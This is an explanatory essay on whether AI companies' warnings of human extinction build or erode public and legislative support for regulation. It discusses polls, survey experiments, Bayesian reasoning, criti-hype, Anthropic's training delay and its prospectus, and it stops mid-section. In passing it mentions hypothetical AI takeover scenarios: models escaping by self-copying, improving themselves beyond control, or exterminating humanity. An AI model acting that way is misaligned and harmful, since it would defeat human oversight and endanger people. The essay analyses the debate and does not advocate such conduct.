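# Whether AI Companies' Warnings of Human Extinction Build or Erode Support for Regulation

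## The warnings and what counts as support for regulation

Existential-risk messaging is public speech claiming that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Computer scientists and campaigners were making such claims long before AI had much of a market. Since 2023, the heads of several frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, have made them too, including leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them also ask governments to regulate their industry. Whether their warnings help bring about regulation depends on what they ask for, which has changed considerably since 2023, and on what counts as support.

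### What company leaders said and what they asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit campaign group backed by Elon Musk, published an open letter that called for a halt to the development of more powerful AI systems and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Musk signed it. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, in New Lines Magazine, recounts that critics told Reuters the signatories were putting imagined catastrophes ahead of present harms such as biased software.

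On May 16, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and guessed that Altman had been thinking of jobs (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said, without mentioning extinction, that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

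Altman's requests were much more specific than his fears. He wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the license away. He also wanted safety standards, including a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape, and independent auditors to check compliance. In his written submission, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked for licensing or registration above a capability threshold and raised the possibility of intergovernmental oversight. When Senator Mazie Hirono questioned the need for licensing, he told her that he wanted it for the approach to artificial general intelligence, not for the models of the day. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying alongside him, argued for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so the industry was already divided.

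Two weeks later, on May 30, a nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety released the best known of these warnings, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The sentence contains no request for a law, an agency or a pause. The center explained in its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to make the most severe concerns easier to voice, and to show experts and public figures how many others shared them. A signature is therefore evidence of a professed belief, but very little evidence of what regulation the signer would accept.

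Over the next two years some of the requests softened. Amodei wrote two public letters about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and recalled in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had had mixed feelings about it. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted his tone with that of his testimony two years earlier. The warnings continued. In September 2025 an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, and he answered that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That phrase could include many outcomes less severe than extinction.

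Amodei made his fullest statement in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay published on January 26, 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed as a warning to the world. He described several ways in which a powerful model might exterminate humanity, for instance by concluding that it was in a video game whose object was to defeat every other player. He denied that such an outcome was inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and thought the odds of overcoming the risks were good. He complained that "some of the least sensible voices" had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and had made a backlash certain. He wanted legislation to start modestly, with transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety practices.

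Altman, too, called for regulation again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) reported him saying that the world "urgently" needed safeguards, and Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quoted him suggesting an international body like the one that inspects nuclear programs.

In June the two companies published detailed proposals eight days apart. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks a federal law should address. Under the plan, a federal center would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes but not block the release. If the center missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks.

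Amodei's June essay went further, arguing that transparency was no longer enough and that the evidence of danger had become undeniable, citing the hacking abilities of his company's model, Claude Mythos Preview. He proposed a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which outside experts would test models for four kinds of risk and the government could block or reverse a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the power to block as the point on which the two plans differ sharply. The two companies cite the same danger but want regulators with very different powers, so saying that "the industry is asking for regulation" hides a major disagreement.

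### Who else gives the warning

People outside the companies give much the same warning, but it is important to distinguish the two groups because academics aren't selling AI models. Of the first fifty signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement, twenty work at companies that develop AI models. Most of the others are academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. The center's labels don't separate company employees from academics. It lists Amodei and Hassabis as "AI Scientists" alongside Hinton, and Altman under "Other Notable Figures".

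Some speakers fit more than one description. Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and has since put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Musk, who finances campaigners and also owns an AI company, has put it as high as 20 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected both figures during the new round of warnings in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, names several former employees, including Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, risking $2 million in shares. These former employees have given up a stake in the product, though a suspicious listener might still object that they formed their views inside the industry.

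Even the 2023 statement came only partly from the industry, since a campaign group wrote it and company leaders signed it. "Industry warning" here means a warning that a current leader or employee of an AI company gives or signs.

### Six outcomes

A warning can change a listener, or a country, in several respects:

- Belief in the risk, e.g. whether a respondent thinks AI could threaten humanity.
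- Trust in the speaker, meaning whether the respondent thinks that person or company honest and competent.
- Approval of a rule when someone asks about it, such as mandatory testing before release. Saying yes to an interviewer costs nothing.
- Salience, which is how much weight people give the issue compared with others, as distinct from which side they take. Someone may favor strict testing of AI and still vote entirely on the price of groceries.
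- Willingness to act: to call a legislator, give money, join a protest or change a vote.
- Laws passed, which no survey can measure.

Belief in a warning and trust in the person giving it can easily move in different directions. A listener might believe Altman about the danger of AI but trust him less for building it anyway. Belief was already widespread in the spring of 2023, when a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity and 22 percent disagreed. *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023) reported the figures the day after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, which Congress never created. Trump voters were more likely than Biden voters to see the threat, by 70 percent to 60, yet by January 2026 Amodei was complaining that the opportunities of AI, not its risks, drove many political decisions.

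The states did more. California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, both transparency laws that Anthropic supported, and Illinois followed with SB 315. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, welcomed all three as steps toward a national standard. These laws don't directly measure public opinion, because a few dozen legislators, lobbyists and staff can get a bill passed that most voters have never heard of, and a popular bill can die in committee.

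### How a survey experiment works

Researchers who want to know how a warning affects opinion usually run a survey experiment. They randomly divide respondents into groups, give each group a different text, and ask everyone the same questions. One group might read a chief executive's warning of extinction, and another a neutral paragraph about AI. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, party, prior worry and all other traits, including those nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the text.

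The design also lets researchers change one thing at a time. A framing effect is the difference in answers when the speaker stays the same but the text stresses a different danger. A messenger effect is the difference when the words stay the same but are attributed to someone else. In real life the two effects usually occur together, because a company head and a civil rights lawyer tend to talk about different dangers.

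Suppose 60 percent of the people who read a neutral text favor mandatory testing, compared with 65 percent of those who read the warning. The effect is 5 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points, so the researchers could only just rule out chance, and with 300 in each group they could not rule it out.

Many surveys ask for a position on a scale instead of a yes or a no, and a half-point shift means more on a five-point scale than on a hundred-point one. To compare such results, researchers compute a standardized effect size, often written *d*:

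*d* = (average with the warning − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If a warning raises the average from 4.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.2, which social scientists conventionally call small. The rise from 60 to 65 percent is a smaller effect, with a *d* of about 0.1. Small effects can matter in politics if they last and many people hear the message, but one experiment rarely shows either.

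Respondents typically read one text, without hearing a counterargument, and answer questions a few minutes later. Also, by 2026 most people in the comparison group had presumably already come across an AI warning, so an experiment measures the effect of one more warning, which may be much smaller than the effect of the first.

An ordinary poll after an event has a worse problem, as the 61 percent figure shows. The Center for AI Safety quoted it in the press release of May 30, 2023 as a sign of growing public concern. Had the pollsters published in June, many readers would have credited the center's statement with the result, but the figure was published thirteen days before the statement. Meyer thought that earlier warnings from Musk, Hinton, Altman and others explained it. They may have, but ChatGPT had also come out six months before, and people were forming opinions by using it. Company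 leaders could also have spoken up because the public was already worried. A matching poll from before the event would show whether opinion had changed, but not which of the things that happened in between had changed it.

### The ceiling effect

Support for a popular rule has little room to rise, which makes any rise hard to measure. A warning that wins over one in five of the people who do not yet favor a rule adds 10 points if support starts at 50 percent, but only 3 points if it starts at 85 percent, because just 15 percent remain to be persuaded. With 1,000 people per group, the margin of error in the second case is also about 3 points, so researchers might well report no effect even though the warning was equally persuasive. The actual gain would probably be even smaller, since the last 15 percent are likely to be the hardest to persuade.

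A drop in support is easy to detect even when support starts near the ceiling. If a warning put off one in five supporters of the rule at 85 percent, support would fall by 17 points. An experiment on a popular rule is therefore fairly good at detecting backlash, meaning opinion moving against what the speaker asked for, but poor at detecting persuasion. Researchers can partly get around this by asking how strongly people favor the rule, by attaching a drawback to it, or by asking about something more contested, such as a ban.

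### Where the three views part

The three main views of industry warnings differ on what listeners conclude when a warning comes from the company selling the product. The first is that people find the warning credible and become more willing to support rules that bind the companies. The second is that people conclude the product must be extraordinarily powerful, so the warning works as advertising, and critics who repeat it spread what Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype". The third is that the important listeners are lawmakers, who ask the largest companies for advice and write rules that suit them, which is a form of regulatory capture. Each view could be right about a different audience, since the first concerns voters, the second customers, and the third lawmakers.

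## The case that industry warnings build support

Sellers usually play down the dangers of their products, so when the head of an AI company says that his product could kill everyone, he appears to be speaking against his own interest. American courts sometimes admit hearsay if it is a "statement against interest", on the theory that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. A voter might reason the same way about Amodei or Altman, and conclude that the danger is real and that the companies need rules.

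The speakers also know more than their audience, because they work with models that the public hasn't seen. That gives the public a reason to believe their warnings. When many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, Musk said on a podcast in September 2026, "I think we should believe them". Legum (2026) quoted the remark in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, an article skeptical of the companies.

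Warnings from insiders are also harder to dismiss, because a senator can't easily tell the people who build the technology that they don't understand it, as he might tell a worried philosopher. A senator who would normally oppose a safety law because the industry calls it ruinous has less reason to do so when some of the industry's best-known executives are asking for one.

### How far a warning should move a listener

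Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, makes the argument more precise. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the listener's odds before she hears the warning, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards.

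Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. She thinks companies would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real, but only 0.1 if it were not, since frightening people about a harmless product is bad for business. A warning then multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6, which brings them to 1.5. A single warning therefore triples her estimate, from 20 to 60 percent.

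Suppose she decides that warnings also help companies sell their products, so that companies would warn with probability 0.5 even if there were no danger. The fraction falls to 1.2, her odds rise only to 0.3, and her belief rises to about 23 percent. If she thinks companies are equally likely to warn whether or not there is danger, the fraction is 1 and her belief stays at 20 percent.

A listener who gives a company's warning no weight keeps the belief she already had. Critics who point out that people distrust AI companies have therefore explained why a warning might fail, but they need a further cause to explain why it would backfire. For her belief in the danger to fall, she would have to think companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger, perhaps because they invent distant threats and keep quiet about real ones for fear of lawsuits. If she thought the chance of a warning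 was 60 percent when the danger is real and 80 percent when it isn't, for example, her belief would drop from 20 percent to about 16 percent. Her support for a rule could also fall without any change in her belief, if the warning made her angry at the speaker or made her associate the rule with a company she dislikes.

The formula also limits how much weight the listener can give to warnings. By her own figures, companies would stay silent with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it isn't. So if a warning raises her estimate of the danger to 60 percent, silence should lower it to 10 percent. If she counts Altman's signature on the 2023 extinction statement as evidence of danger, she should also count the absence of Meta's leaders as evidence against it.

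She also cannot count every signature in full. A second warning with a fraction of 6 would take her from 60 to 90 percent only if the second speaker decided independently of the first, and executives read each other's essays and sign the same statements. The same caution applies to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, though not to slow the research itself. Those employees may also have influenced one another's decisions to sign.

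### Alexander's evidence that the warnings are sincere

Most of the disagreement is about how likely companies would be to issue warnings if there were no danger. In October 2026, Alexander argued that they aren't inventing the danger. He said that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the plots critics allege would be "incredibly dumb".

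For the experts, he relied mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

Answers to questions like this depend a lot on wording. In the previous round of the survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), respondents got differently worded questions about extinction, and between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the question, put the chance of such an outcome at 10 percent or more. On one wording, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares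 these figures with the answers of a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject and averaged about 50 percent beforehand. Self-selection could distort a survey of researchers too, but Grace and colleagues checked who had replied and found similar response rates in most groups.

A more basic objection is that the respondents may not know much about this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the 2023 round, complained to Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the questions never specified how extinction would happen. These are good reasons not to treat 10 percent as a measurement of the risk. But Alexander only needs to show that people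 without AI companies have the same worry, and the survey shows they do.

Alexander's individual cases are more mixed. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but also that Hinton was at Google until he quit to speak out. He also mentions Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with both men, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried about the danger. LeCun's example supports Alexander's case because it shows that owning an AI company doesn't automatically lead a person to issue warnings.

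People who have left the companies are probably better witnesses. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and likely gave up millions of dollars in shares. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives tone it down for the press. If he is right, those executives are understating their fear, which would make little sense as marketing. This is one man's account of private conversations, but he was accusing his former employers of irresponsibility and had little to gain by protecting them. In November, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, went further than the companies have and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

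However, Alexander says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked at one. This helps him show that the companies didn't invent the worry, but it weakens the argument from inside knowledge. If insiders and outsiders are equally alarmed, then what insiders have seen doesn't seem to have changed their minds much, and someone who has already heard Bengio's warning learns little from Altman's.

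### What the early record proves

Alexander gives more detailed evidence about Amodei than about any other company leader. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while Amodei had no job in technology, he debated the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others; the transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

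Amodei almost certainly believes his warnings, because he was making them several years before he founded his company, and it would be very odd to start promoting a product that early. But the anecdote about Brockman, who was helping to run the same company as Amodei, is a reminder that this evidence concerns one man and can't establish the sincerity of everyone who signs a statement.

Even Amodei could be warning of a danger that isn't real, either because he is lying or because he is honestly mistaken. The second probability in the formula covers both possibilities, and his early record rules out only lying. It makes honest error more of a concern, because a person who was already worried in 2013, when none of today's models existed, would probably be worried now whether or not today's models were dangerous. For a listener who knows this, the probabilities might be something like 0.95 and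 0.8, and the warning would raise her estimate that the danger is real from 20 percent to only about 23 percent. That is the same small rise as in the case where warnings sell, even if she believes he is sincere.

She would learn more from changes in what Amodei says than from restatements of his views from 2013. In June 2026, he went from asking for transparency laws to asking that the government be able to block a release, in response to a particular model's hacking abilities.

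Alexander's remaining claim, that the plots would be bad strategy, seems plausible. Talk of extinction can frighten customers and recruits, and it gives legislators a reason to impose rules that the company doesn't control. But companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, and a speaker who expects nothing to come of a warning has little reason to withhold it. In *What Are the AI Giants Really Up to?*, Mattera (2026) suspects that AI leaders mention government involvement assuming it will be weak or never arrive.

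A better argument against a single industry plot is that parts of the industry are working against the warnings. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, attributes much of the online campaign against people who warn about AI to industry insiders and political groups who want the technology left unregulated. Those insiders, at least, don't seem to think the warnings are good for them, though the warnings might still be good for Anthropic.

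### Why sincerity doesn't settle what listeners infer

Listeners don't have a 62-page transcript in front of them, but they can see that the companies keep building. Mattera infers from this that the leaders can't literally mean what they say, because if they did, they would talk about dismantling AI and not just slowing it down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Amodei replies that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers build the technology, rather than being fixed. He also thinks that stopping is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not develop it first. Someone who accepts these premises can sincerely fear AI and still build it, so Mattera's inference fails as logic. It may still describe the way many people think, however, and few of them will read the essay.

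Listeners who believe the speaker is sincere could think even worse of him. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says that when people think they may be about to destroy the world and go "full speed ahead" anyway, it is natural to ask whether they are a death cult. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) adds that the careful justification for racing ahead amounts in practice to the same plan as the jingoistic one, since both require the good people to get there first. The death cult reaction is a possible cause of the backlash, which can't be explained by listeners merely discounting the warnings. Whether it makes them want more regulation or less is an empirical question, and experiments on speakers and their motives bear on it.

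### The training delay as a costly signal

A company can answer these doubts with what economists call a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive for a company that didn't mean what it said. In September, even after Amodei had called for a slowdown, Legum wrote that there was no substantive indication of Anthropic reining in its own development.

The November essay was partly an answer to that complaint. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei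 calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

Outside forecasters thought the six-week delay would do little to slow AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought it was slightly too low. The group expected more from the 14-day wait, which would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much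 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, said the 14 days left him nearly speechless. He compared the offer to slowing a car from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

How strongly a delay signals sincerity depends on what the company gives up, which these estimates of the benefit to the world don't measure. A company could lose a great deal of revenue by releasing a model six weeks late and still postpone dangerous AI by only two days, because its rivals and its own researchers would keep working. The 2-to-3-day figure is therefore a good reason to doubt that the delay improves safety much, but a much weaker reason to doubt Amodei's sincerity.

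It is hard to establish how much Anthropic gave up. Outsiders can't easily tell when the training run would otherwise have started, and better security for the weights also protects the company's most valuable property. Investors did not seem alarmed. *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and the essay contained much besides the delay. But if investors value a company more highly for holding back, even a company that doesn't fear its own models would have a reason to do so.

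## The case that the warnings work as advertising

The idea that a frightening claim can help sell a technology is older than ChatGPT. In his February 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, complained about critics, many of them fellow academics, who accepted sellers' claims that a new technology would bring enormous change but turned the promises into threats. He called this criti-hype, criticism that feeds on hype and produces more of it.

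Two of Vinsel's examples were Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Zuboff argues that companies such as Google and Facebook collect data on people's behavior to predict and steer it. In the documentary, former employees of such companies describe social media as a way to manipulate minds. Vinsel thought the evidence for these powers was weak, and that the critics had largely accepted what the companies told their advertisers. The claim that Facebook can steer behavior gives businesses a reason to buy ads there, even when it comes from a critic.

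Vinsel pointed out that scholars benefit too, because funders pay for research on the ethics of "emerging technologies" and are more likely to do so if the technology is going to change everything. He wanted critics to find out whether a technology works before worrying about what it will do, and to spend more time on problems people already have, which often involve old and dull technologies. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a similar complaint he made in 2024, that researchers who denounce technological harms in public tend to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which aren't causing the harm.

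### From critics to sellers

Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" for outsiders who repeat a sales pitch. Its meaning has widened with AI because the heads of the companies give the warning themselves. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode with Vinsel as guest, applied the term to extinction talk in general.

The argument is that a claim of world-ending danger is also a claim of extraordinary power. Killing everyone would be extremely hard, and software that could do it would have to plan, deceive and write code better than the people trying to stop it. Software that capable could also do routine work, such as answering customers' email. An executive who warns of extinction can therefore advertise the technology's power while sounding worried instead of boastful.

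Warnings don't work as advertising for every kind of danger. In his 2026 post *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick report on the risk that its F-150 pickups will burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself*, about models that improve themselves beyond human control, is just as absurd. But Ford would never publish such a report because a truck that catches fire is simply a bad truck, whereas an AI that escapes control by improving itself is dangerous because it is so capable. An AI company that warned customers about leaked data or invented facts would, like Ford, be admitting to a defect, and nobody accuses AI companies of exaggerating those problems to raise sales.

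Critics who call the warnings marketing disagree about what is wrong with them. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist, say they think the claims about AI's capabilities are false. They begin with a late 2023 Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone present for their p(doom) and heard answers from 0 to 90 percent. They regard the number as fantasy presented as statistics, and the language around it as "a ruse" that leaves listeners in awe of the technology and blind to the harm it does now. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end", because both think AI is imminent and inevitable.

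In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes a weaker claim that is harder to refute. He accepts that the risks can be real, but argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. He thinks the warnings of Amodei and of Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

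Newport's charge is mainly moral. He argues that companies that believe their warnings must stop building and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that don't are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He calls the practice "doom trolling" and wants the companies to behave like ordinary sellers, who explain what a product does and promise that it won't cause a catastrophe.

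Proof that AI is as capable as the companies claim would badly weaken Bender and Hanna's argument but not Serazio's, because an advertisement can be accurate. Proof that Amodei is sincere would not weaken Serazio's argument either, and Newport would still condemn Amodei, since his dilemma faults Amodei whether or not he is sincere.

### Are the capabilities inflated?

Bender and Hanna finished their book in late 2024, and later evidence has contradicted them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure for the best models was about an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that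 the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

Critics who still say AI capabilities are exaggerated tend to rely on older results. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer (2026) wrote that language models only predict text, and cited an experiment in which AI tools made programmers 19 percent slower. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) cited the same result that November in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. METR ran the experiment with sixteen experienced programmers and the tools of early 2025. The result was striking at the time, especially because the programmers had expected to be faster, but it is very weak evidence about models released a year and a half later.

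Newport treated *When AI builds itself* as publicity. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan in it as "closing the loop", or having AI models build better AI models. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. The report Newport objected to was therefore describing something Anthropic is trying to do, which makes it much harder to believe that the company invented the possibility for effect. This is not reassuring, though, and Newport could fairly answer that it puts Anthropic on the worse side of his dilemma.

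None of this shows that AI will kill anyone. A model can do 27 hours of a programmer's work without any tendency to resist human control, and METR's tasks don't measure that tendency. Bender and Hanna's objection to putting a number on p(doom) also still holds, because there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate one. But their explanation of the warnings as a way to make feeble products look strong has become hard to defend. By Vinsel's own standard, a critic who repeats a seller's claim about capability spreads hype only if the claim is inflated, and the companies' claims have held up well, at least for software.

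### Marketing as a motive

People who call the warnings marketing may mean that companies issue them in order to sell, that the warnings do attract customers and investors, or that they make governments regulate less. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a sincere warning might raise the share price, or a company might issue a warning to attract customers and frighten them away instead.

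The best evidence that a company has knowingly used fear to sell is a television commercial that Anthropic showed during a World Cup quarterfinal in July 2026. It begins with a burning house. A voice asks who will "hit the brakes if we need to", and the picture changes to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The commercial ends with the slogan "There's hope in hard questions". Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took it as an attempt to persuade viewers that Anthropic's people are the good guys of the industry.

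Anthropic's commercial reminds people of the danger, but it hardly mentions how powerful Claude is and mostly presents Anthropic as trustworthy. Fear helps the seller in a different way here, by making customers look for the most careful supplier. This requires customers to believe in the danger and to think competitors are careless, so it works better for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to concentrate on safety, than for OpenAI.

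Most AI commercials are nothing like this. Serazio studied more than seventy of them and found themes including efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. He mentions commercials in which AI helps with a book club, a child's fan letter and a eulogy. If marketing departments thought that extinction sold chatbots, they would presumably refer to it more often in their commercials.

Private behavior is better evidence of motive than commercials are. Besides the 2013 debate, Alexander reports that Amodei, while at OpenAI, constantly told colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release. That is an odd thing to say inside a company if he wanted to promote its products. Some of Amodei's public statements would also make poor advertising. In his January 2026 essay, he ranked AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the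 world* (2026) quotes his admission there that this was "somewhat awkward" for him to say.

If skeptics count even candor as good marketing because it is disarming, nothing Amodei could say would count against their theory, since confident, frightened and self-accusing statements would all fit it. Bender and Hanna avoid this problem by not insisting on intent. Although "con" and "ruse" imply deliberate deceit, the two concede that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, and say what matters is whether those sellers can sell it.

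### Do the warnings bring in customers and investors?

Luccioni and LaCroix describe the commercial effect most directly. They write that when executives proclaim that a technology can destroy civilization, this "implicitly certifies its immense power, inevitability, and, therefore, market value". The hypothesis is reasonable, but neither they nor Serazio test it. Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of whether extinction warnings raise sales or investment, though people often assert that they do.

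Anthropic's prospectus offers some indirect evidence. American companies can be sued for misleading investors in such a document, so they have strong reasons to list everything that could go wrong. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business, and that Anthropic warned the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

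Anthropic's filing mentions extinction in the section that lists reasons not to buy the shares. Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats failures to control the models mostly as ordinary engineering problems, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If its executives believed that danger attracted investors, the filing was an obvious place to emphasize it. This is only moderate evidence that they didn't believe it, because lawyers write these documents defensively and investors had already been hearing Amodei's warnings for years.

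Anthropic also told investors that its reputation for safety could cost it money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic had already lost a very large customer in February 2026, when President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about terms of use, not extinction, but Anthropic warned that it could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases.

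On the other side, Anthropic has grown enormously while issuing more warnings than anyone. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026. Amodei had published his long essay on the dangers in January. Neither that timing nor the slower growth that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter, when the alarm was loudest, shows whether warnings attract or repel customers, because companies choose models for many reasons and OpenAI's leaders had warned of extinction too. The executives who spoke to Axios were worried about cost, and one pointed to free models that he thought were as good.

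Researchers could do much better than this. For investors, the usual method is an event study, which compares how a share moved on the day of some news with how it would normally have moved, given the rest of the market:

abnormal return = actual return − β × market return

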